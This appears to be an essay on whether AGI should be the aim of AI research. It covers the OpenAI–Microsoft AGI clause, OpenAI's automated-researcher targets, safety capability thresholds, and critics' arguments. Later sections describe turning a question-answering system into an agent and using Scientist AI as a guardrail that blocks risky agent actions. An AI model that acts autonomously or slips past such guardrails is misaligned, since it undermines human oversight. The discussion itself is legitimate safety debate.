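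By mid-2025 OpenAI and Microsoft were quarrelling openly. Altman suggested that AGI was in sight. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, dismissed this as hype and said the real test would be world economic growth of 10% a year, roughly three times the usual rate. Each man's view of AGI suited his company's position under the contract. Microsoft wanted to remove the clause, and it could block OpenAI's restructuring. One compromise under discussion was to replace "AGI" with "artificial superintelligence", which would have delayed the argument but was no clearer a term.

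Under the agreement that OpenAI (2025) announced in October, a panel of independent experts would check any declaration of AGI. Microsoft could keep using OpenAI's models until 2032, including any built after AGI, and could now pursue AGI by itself. This largely abandoned the clause's original purpose, because Microsoft would no longer be denied access to AGI. The panel's verdict still mattered financially, because OpenAI reportedly paid Microsoft 20% of its revenue, and these payments would stop accruing once the panel verified AGI. If OpenAI's revenue were $50 billion a year, a verdict twelve months earlier would have saved it $10 billion.

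Under the new terms, whichever company could persuade the experts would benefit. Independent experts were better judges than a board with an interest in the answer, but the announcement did not give them a test to apply. They would have had to choose among the same disputed definitions as everyone else, and billions of dollars would have depended on their choice.

OpenAI and Microsoft said jointly on 27 February 2026 that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for recognising it were unchanged, but they replaced both two months later. Under the terms that OpenAI (2026) published on 27 April, it pays Microsoft the same percentage through 2030, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison concluded from this phrase that the AGI clause no longer applied. Microsoft's licence runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI can sell its products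 through any cloud provider.

OpenAI gave simplicity and predictability as the reasons, and these are believable. Two companies planning data centres years ahead need to know what they will owe each other, and a fixed date such as 2030, unlike the arrival of AGI, doesn't need a panel to confirm it. With AGI apparently getting closer, each side also had more to lose from an unfavourable verdict. Under this agreement, OpenAI now pays the same regardless of whether or when it builds AGI. When Brockman said in September that he thought AGI was here, the remark didn't change what OpenAI owed, though a year earlier it could have started a very expensive dispute.

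Microsoft has used its freedom too, and is now building models that could compete directly with OpenAI's, according to *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* (Sweezy, 2026).

### Automated research

Altman had already found a substitute for AGI as a goal inside the company. Asked in October 2025 when AGI would happen, he replied that the term had become "hugely overloaded", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed*. He preferred to define and aim for "a true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, with an intern-level research assistant by September 2026. Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026) reports that he called these targets the "core thrust of our research program". The company therefore uses them to choose projects, for which AGI was a poor guide.

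OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had reached the intern target. It defines an intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, coding agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day that a person worked, and the median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at OpenAI's public prices.

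The evidence of independence is weaker. In over half of the cases where agents succeeded at tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, someone had stepped in at least once. This doesn't contradict the claim, since an intern also needs supervision, but it shows how broad the phrase "under human direction" is. OpenAI also wrote the definition, took the measurements and announced the result itself.

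OpenAI's target for 2028 has already become less clear. In June 2026 Altman and Pachocki wrote only that AI systems may by then do "a significant fraction" of OpenAI's research alongside its staff, which is much weaker than a true automated researcher. By September the company was again promising an automated AI researcher by 2028. Someone still has to decide what would count as meeting the target.

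Automating research is an incremental goal in method, because OpenAI can break the job into tasks and count how many its agents complete. It uses Epoch AI's list, which divides AI research into six kinds of work: deciding what to do, designing experiments, building code and datasets, running experiments, analysing the results and communicating them. Early in 2026 the agents mostly wrote code. They have since taken on more troubleshooting and monitoring, but high-level planning remains a tiny part of their output.

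The reason for choosing to automate AI research is revolutionary, because a system that does this work could help build whatever abilities are still missing. The Information calls automated research a long-standing "holy grail" for companies like OpenAI. But it could prove to be another false first step if, as Wiblin warns, automation of the messier parts of research lags far behind that of coding.

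### Capability thresholds

Companies also divide general ability into parts in their safety policies. These policies include capability thresholds, which are levels of a dangerous ability, such as hacking, at which a company has promised to add safeguards. A company can apply a threshold without deciding whether a model is an AGI. A narrow program for breaking into computers could cross a threshold for hacking, while a broad but mediocre system might not cross any.

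Capability thresholds can affect daily work more than a mission statement does. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have "critical" hacking abilities under its Preparedness Framework, and restricted work on the model to more secure systems. Over the next week, the computing power that researchers used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, but their use of other models rose by 17.2%, enough to make up for about 85% of the drop. These figures imply that Astra-class models had accounted for about a quarter of this computing and that the total fell by only about 2%, so the restrictions mostly shifted work to other models.

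A threshold has some of the same weaknesses as the Microsoft clause, but with the incentives reversed. Under the clause, OpenAI stood to gain from declaring AGI early. A company that finds its model has crossed a threshold faces delays and extra costs, so it has a reason to set the threshold high or to doubt the evidence. OpenAI deserves some credit for acting in August before it was sure.

A threshold is normally a limit rather than a goal, but an automated AI researcher is both OpenAI's main research target and something its safety policy treats as a hazard. Under the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracks AI self-improvement as a danger, alongside hacking and biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic's threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" covers much the same ability. OpenAI acknowledges that it does not yet know how to safely reach AI that fully improves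 itself, and says that it will slow down or stop if it cannot make its systems safe enough. If it reaches its research target in March 2028, that success could oblige it to slow down or stop.

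## Should general intelligence be the aim?

AGI companies have committed billions of dollars to building AGI, which most respondents to the AAAI survey considered a lower priority than achieving an acceptable balance of risks and benefits. Critics of the goal say that it is too vague to guide research, that it mainly serves the people who promote it, that AGI's arrival would matter less than how people use AI, or that pursuing AGI is more dangerous than the alternatives. Some of these objections conflict. For example, someone who thinks AGI is a myth has little reason to fear it.

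### Vagueness

A research goal should help people choose between projects and judge their progress. According to critics, AGI can do neither, because people mean such different things by it. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, argue that AGI as a goal also worsens six problems, which they call traps:

- **Illusion of consensus:** People who use the same word assume they have the same goal. Two researchers may both want AGI, although one means a system that can do most paid work and the other a system that learns as efficiently as a person.
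- **Supercharging bad science:** Vague concepts lead to claims that nobody can test. One team presented a model's ability to link particular objects with a wider visual context as evidence of "imagination".
- **Presuming value-neutrality:** Researchers treat a choice about values as a technical matter. Legg and Hutter's measure of universal intelligence looks neutral, but someone has to decide which environments count most.
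- **Goal lottery:** A goal wins through luck or incentives, not merit. OpenAI defines AGI by economically valuable work, which suits a company with investors but leaves out unpaid work such as caring for a parent.
- **Generality debt:** Developers rely on a system's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for. If they advertise an algorithm that can act in any environment, nobody can say what its normal operating conditions are, so nobody can test it under them.
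- **Normalised exclusion:** The people a system affects have no say in its goals. Image software from large companies mistook Black people for gorillas in 2015, and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues say the problem was still occurring more than eight years later.

They recommend that researchers state their goals much more specifically, pursue many goals by many methods, and include more disciplines and communities in choosing those goals. This could mean dividing computing power more evenly among approaches.

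Several of these problems don't depend on AGI. The image software was narrow, and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues' other example of a goal lottery, the pursuit of record benchmark scores, is typical of the incremental approach. They claim only that talk of AGI makes the problems worse, but they support this with examples and don't compare AGI research with the rest of the field. Their case is strongest on the illusion of consensus, because OpenAI and Microsoft put "AGI" into a contract and spent years disagreeing about it.

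The recommendation to pursue many goals is good, and the history of neural networks supports it. But the same reasoning supports letting some people pursue AGI, since those who did so twenty years ago were a small and unpopular minority. The argument therefore counts against making AGI the whole field's goal, but some researchers can still pursue it. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues add that if the field must have a single goal, it should be to support and benefit people. This is at least as vague as AGI, and OpenAI would say it already has that goal.

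They also consider whether a better definition would solve the problem. They credit Morris and colleagues with separating the disagreements about AGI, and admit they cannot rule out a definition that avoids the traps. But they argue that people usually want AGI to be a single unifying vision, which conflicts with having many goals, and that the word would attract hype however carefully researchers defined it.

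Another response is to choose a different goal. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Judah Goldfeder, Yann LeCun and two colleagues argue that a goal should be feasible, consistent and possible to assess. They think definitions of AGI based on human ability are inconsistent, because people are not general. For example, Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player in history, but he plays far worse than a program that is fairly easy to write. Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk object that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They argue that a brain could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real people have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny share of all possible problems.

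This dispute is mostly about the word "general", since both sides agree that people can learn a wide range of things but not everything. Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing AGI as the aim with a system that can learn to outperform people at any human task and can also learn useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure success by how fast the system learns. Their proposal is clearer than most definitions of AGI, but also more ambitious than many. It leaves "useful" undefined, so someone still has to decide which tasks matter.

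Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, defended the vague term "artificial general intelligence" in June 2026, arguing that a destination can be clear from far away and become ambiguous on arrival. Someone driving from London to Manchester can follow the signs for hours without knowing exactly where Manchester begins, but needs an address once they reach the suburbs.

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, describes AGI in much the same way, as a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. A vague idea was enough in the early 2000s, when programs recognised zip codes or filtered spam, but today's systems meet some definitions of AGI and fall well short of others. In April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, serious people announced that AGI had arrived, while others still thought it was at least a decade away.

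Irving's reply shows that a term can be vague and still useful, so vagueness alone doesn't prove that the early AGI researchers chose badly. The reply is a weaker justification for using the term now. Irving is also a little generous about the past, because the group that wrote the 2012 roadmap could not agree on a starting point and agreed mainly on what narrow AI lacked.

Toner recommends that people who expect AI to change the world name the specific development they have in mind, such as fully automated AI research, AI that adapts as well as people do, or AI that no longer needs people to supply its energy and chips. OpenAI has partly done this by making an automated researcher its target.

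### Interests

The sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender argue in *The Myth of AGI* (2025) that the vagueness of the term "AGI" helps executives attract private and public money while avoiding responsibility for what their products do. They cite Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who said people should not worry about AI's carbon emissions because AGI will solve climate change. AI is already producing those emissions, and nobody can hold Schmidt responsible if the solution never comes.

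*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) distinguishes ordinary hype from "deep hype". Ordinary hype is a promise of something soon, and it fades when people are disappointed. Deep hype is a promise to transform civilisation at some indefinite date, so nobody can check it and investors keep paying. The paper's main example is OpenAI, which raised up to $40 billion in April 2025 in what was then the largest private funding round for a technology start-up.

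Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, look to ideology to explain the pursuit of AGI. Their 2024 paper, as summarised in Jaiswal's *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2025), connects this pursuit with seven movements, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism (the view that effects on the far future are among the most important in ethics). Gebru and Torres trace these movements to twentieth-century eugenics, partly through a shared preoccupation with IQ. DAIR, Gebru's research institute, says on its own page, also titled *The TESCREAL Bundle*, that the systems built in pursuit of AGI harm marginalised groups and centralise power.

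These critics make claims about motives, about whether AGI is feasible and about public attention, and each needs different evidence.

Contracts, funding and public statements show that AGI companies benefit from talk of AGI, but not that money created the goal. Around 2007, an interest in AGI was more likely to damage a career than to make anyone rich. Ideology doesn't fully explain the goal either, since Turing and McCarthy wanted machines with general intelligence before most of the seven movements existed.

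In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Ozy Brennan accepts that the label identifies some assumptions common in Silicon Valley, but objects that it treats people who disagree with each other as a single movement. Eliezer Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research because he expects AI to kill everyone, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks delay causes deaths. Brennan thinks the real disagreement between Torres and longtermists is about facts. People who think AI could cause extinction within 30 years worry about AI, while others worry more about climate change.

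Belsunces Gonçalves's argument has a different problem. He counts both promises of abundance and warnings of extinction as hype, so almost anything an AI leader says about AGI would support his theory. Some of the promises can also be checked, such as Altman's target of building an AI research intern by September 2026. And he places an open letter calling for a pause in AI development after Altman's May 2023 testimony to the US Senate, but the letter came out in March.

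Whether AGI is feasible is a separate question from who profits from the idea, because people can profit from a true claim. A drug company has an obvious interest in saying that its drug works, but a trial can still show whether it does. Hanna and Bender describe ChatGPT as proficient at one thing, predicting words from other words. This is a fair description of pretraining, but it doesn't capture what the models can do, which includes writing programs and mathematical proofs. Belsunces Gonçalves says that AGI is not technically feasible, but relies partly on papers from 2019 and 2020 that predate most of this progress. Tests of current models still give good reasons to doubt that they learn as people do.

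Some people claim that talk of AGI distracts attention from present harms such as biased decisions and job losses. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested part of this claim with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read none.

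Headlines about existential threats made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, which people considered more likely than a catastrophe throughout. In the second experiment, participants who read the threatening headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That drop narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests, and it did not appear in the larger third experiment.

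*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from public debate, where attention to immediate problems has held steady or grown alongside discussion of extinction. But as *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out, an experiment on individuals doesn't show what happens to research funding or regulators' agendas. Schmidt's remark about climate change is also a promise that AGI will solve a problem, which may distract people more than a warning that AGI will kill them.

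### Adoption

In *AGI is not a milestone* (AI Snake Oil, May 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to keep improving but deny that reaching AGI would be an important event. They contrast it with the first atomic bomb, which had undoubtedly exploded and which changed the world within weeks. They expect AGI's arrival to be open to doubt and its effects to take longer.

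Narayanan and Kapoor's main argument is that AI affects the economy only when people adopt it. Companies have to develop useful products, train their staff and reorganise their work, and governments have to adapt the law. With electricity, computers and the internet, this took decades. They therefore expect the arrival of AGI to have little immediate effect. They also argue that whether a system meets OpenAI's economic definition of AGI depends as much on the world as on the system. For example, whether an AI system can outperform a medical researcher depends partly on whether society lets it run large experiments on people.

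They apply the same reasoning to danger. A system's capability is what it can do, while its power depends on what people allow it to control. A highly capable system with no access to money, laboratories or the internet has little power.

Events have partly supported Narayanan and Kapoor. When Greg Brockman said in September 2026 that AGI was here, most businesses and governments had no reason to change their plans. But Narayanan and Kapoor were wrong to say that a declaration of AGI would have no implications for businesses. When they wrote this, a declaration could have ended Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology, although because of a contract rather than anything AGI could do.

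A more serious objection is that AI could automate AI research before most of the economy has adopted it. The few companies that build the models could use them in their own work straight away, without retraining millions of workers or waiting for new laws. OpenAI's agents already do much of its coding. If this accelerated research, more capable systems might arrive while most businesses were still learning to use the old ones.

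Narayanan and Kapoor reply that AI research has its own bottlenecks, including computing power, money and data that can only come from the real world. Suppose that agents do a share f of the research s times as fast as people, and that everything else takes as long as before. The whole process then speeds up by a factor of

1 / [(1 − f) + f/s].

If agents do 80% of the work 100 times as fast, research speeds up only about 4.8-fold, because the remaining 20% still takes its usual time. That bottleneck would limit the speedup to fivefold even if the agents were infinitely fast. But a 4.8-fold speedup would still fit ten years of progress into about two.

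This also affects Narayanan and Kapoor's view of competition between countries. They think a lead of a few months matters little if adoption takes decades. But if progress were 4.8 times as fast, a six-month lead would equal more than two years of progress at the old pace. That could matter a great deal in hacking or weapons research, where a government doesn't need the rest of the economy to adopt anything.

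Narayanan and Kapoor concede that AI might improve itself rapidly, and that this could have sudden effects before AI is widely adopted. They want an early warning system for it. They point out that definitions of AGI don't track this ability. A system could automate AI research and still be unable to make coffee in an unfamiliar house, or could match people at most jobs without speeding up research much. They make a good case that AGI is the wrong milestone to watch for, but automated AI research may be a better one.

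### Safer alternatives

Gebru and Torres also make an engineering argument that doesn't depend on anyone's motives. Engineers test a machine under the conditions in which people will use it. A system meant to do everything has no definite list of such conditions, so nobody can test it properly for safety. Gebru and Torres therefore want researchers to build "well-defined, well-scoped systems".

A requirement to test a system in every situation it might meet would, taken literally, also rule out hiring people. Hospitals check a new doctor's qualifications, limit what she may do and supervise her, but they don't test her in every situation. Developers can similarly test a general model for one use, or for a particular danger such as hacking. But models have more uneven abilities than doctors do, so a model's success on one test is weaker evidence of how well it will do other tasks.

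Rediff's *AGI Dream 'Meaningless'* (2026) reports Yoshua Bengio's view that AI has "jagged intelligence", so a system can be dangerous in one respect while weak in others. Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, therefore thinks waiting for AGI is a mistake and wants scientists to test for the dangerous abilities directly.

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, argued in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that the greatest danger comes from combining high intelligence, generality and autonomy. Companies could instead build tools that lack at least one of these. AlphaFold, for example, is highly capable but only predicts the structures of molecules and doesn't pursue projects of its own. The argument also assumes that such tools can provide most of the benefits people want from AGI and that they will remain tools.

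In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio and colleagues propose a system called Scientist AI, which would have no goals in the world. It would develop theories to explain data and answer questions, estimating how uncertain each answer is. Researchers could use it to speed up science, including work on AI safety. Scientist AI could answer questions about any subject, so it would not be narrow. Bengio's objection is mainly to autonomous agents, not to general intelligence.

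One reply is that agents are more useful. A customer with broken software would usually prefer a system that fixes it to one that explains the likely cause, so a company that sells only advice may lose business to one that sells agents. General systems may have a further advantage. *Microsoft's CEO Satya Nadella says he doesn't believe in AGI* quotes a question to Nadella in which Dwarkesh Patel imagined copies of one model learning every job in the economy and combining what they learned. A company with such a model could pull far ahead of its rivals.

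Competition explains why companies will probably build general agents, but it doesn't show that they should. Companies also face competitive pressure to pollute, and governments respond with rules that apply to all of them. The reply does show that one company would achieve little by building only tools unless its rivals, including those abroad, did the same.

Supporters of specialisation answer that narrow systems can compete on quality. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that learning unrelated tasks can make a network worse at each of them, and conclude that the AI "that folds our proteins" should not also fold laundry. They concede that learning one task can help with another when the two share a common structure. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) proposes coordinated groups of specialised systems as a more attainable way to get the benefits people expect from AGI, an idea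 similar to Drexler's AI services.

A general system can use specialist systems instead of being the best at everything itself. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a language model that plays chess badly but can download and use a chess engine. The model gains the engine's skill and keeps its own breadth. This weakens the safety argument for building specialists, because an agent with access to enough of them has all of their abilities.

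Narrow or passive systems will also probably not stay that way. Next-word prediction looked like a narrow task until GPT-2 began to translate and summarise. Someone could turn a system that only answers questions into an agent with a short program that queries it for the command most likely to achieve some goal, runs the command, reports the result and queries it again. Toner (2025), in *Unresolved Debates on the Future of AI*, counts whether AI systems will remain tools among the main open disputes in AI policy.

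Bengio and colleagues expect some people will build agents anyway, and suggest using Scientist AI as a guardrail. It could estimate the probability that an agent's next action will cause serious harm, and block the action if that probability is too high. The limit would have to be extremely low. If agents take a million actions a day and the guardrail allows a one-in-a-thousand chance of harm each time, it could let through as many as a thousand harmful actions a day. With a limit of one in a billion, it would let through at most one every thousand days on average, but only if its estimates were accurate for events that rare.

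### The case for the aim

Most supporters of AGI want it for what it could do for science. Hassabis has said that it "can solve what I call root-node problems in the world", meaning problems whose solutions would make many other advances possible. His examples include curing terrible diseases and finding new sources of energy. Altman expects scientific progress to become much faster and thinks this "may surpass everything else" that AGI does. Belsunces Gonçalves quotes both men as examples of hype, but their argument deserves a separate answer. The argument assumes that a shortage of skilled thinking holds science back, and that AGI would supply far more skilled thinking.

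This is most convincing in mathematics, where a proof is useful as soon as someone has checked it. It is less convincing in medicine, where AGI might find a promising drug in a day but doctors would still have to test it on patients and wait for the results. Narayanan and Kapoor go further and deny that producing new findings is the bottleneck in science. Jaiswal points out that hunger and war don't persist simply because people lack intelligence. Both objections are reasons to expect smaller benefits, but some benefits would remain. Many diseases can't be cured because nobody knows how, and more adoption can't help until someone finds out.

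Supporters also expect knowledge to transfer between problems. A person who learns statistics for biology can use it in economics, and language models seem to benefit similarly from training on many kinds of text. Such transfer would matter most for unexpected problems. DeepMind's protein-folding breakthrough came about four years after AlphaGo's victory. At that rate, one team would need four thousand years to build specialised systems for a thousand problems, while a general system could start on a new problem immediately, perhaps with help from existing specialists.

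Narrow programs may be unable to provide some benefits on their own. Developing a better battery, for example, involves reading the literature, predicting the properties of materials, running experiments and working out how a factory could make the battery cheaply. A narrow program can help with one of these steps, but people have to connect them. A general system could find that a promising material will be too expensive and change the search before anyone spends a year on it.

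Another reason to build AGI is to understand intelligence itself, a goal Hassabis included in DeepMind's mission. Building AGI would not guarantee that understanding, since engineers built today's language models without a theory of how they think. But scientists could copy a working AGI, change one part and repeat the same experiment thousands of times, which they can't do with a human brain.

*Smart Enough to Go Extinct* (2026) questions the assumption behind all of these hopes, that general intelligence is extremely valuable. It argues that evolution hasn't yet shown this, because humans haven't existed for long by evolutionary standards, but it doesn't conclude that AI research should stop. Survival over millions of years is a poor test of the value of benefits such as a cure for cancer. It is more relevant to the risks of general intelligence, since an ability that brings large benefits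 for a few centuries could still destroy the species that has it.

Most of these benefits require broad scientific ability, but not every human ability, and they may not require autonomy. A system that helps to cure diseases doesn't need a sense of humor or goals of its own. If Scientist AI works as Bengio hopes, it could provide much of what Hassabis wants from AGI, although people would still have to run the experiments and carry out the plans. That would be slower than handing all the work to an agent, and supporters of AGI would have to show that the speed justifies the added risk.
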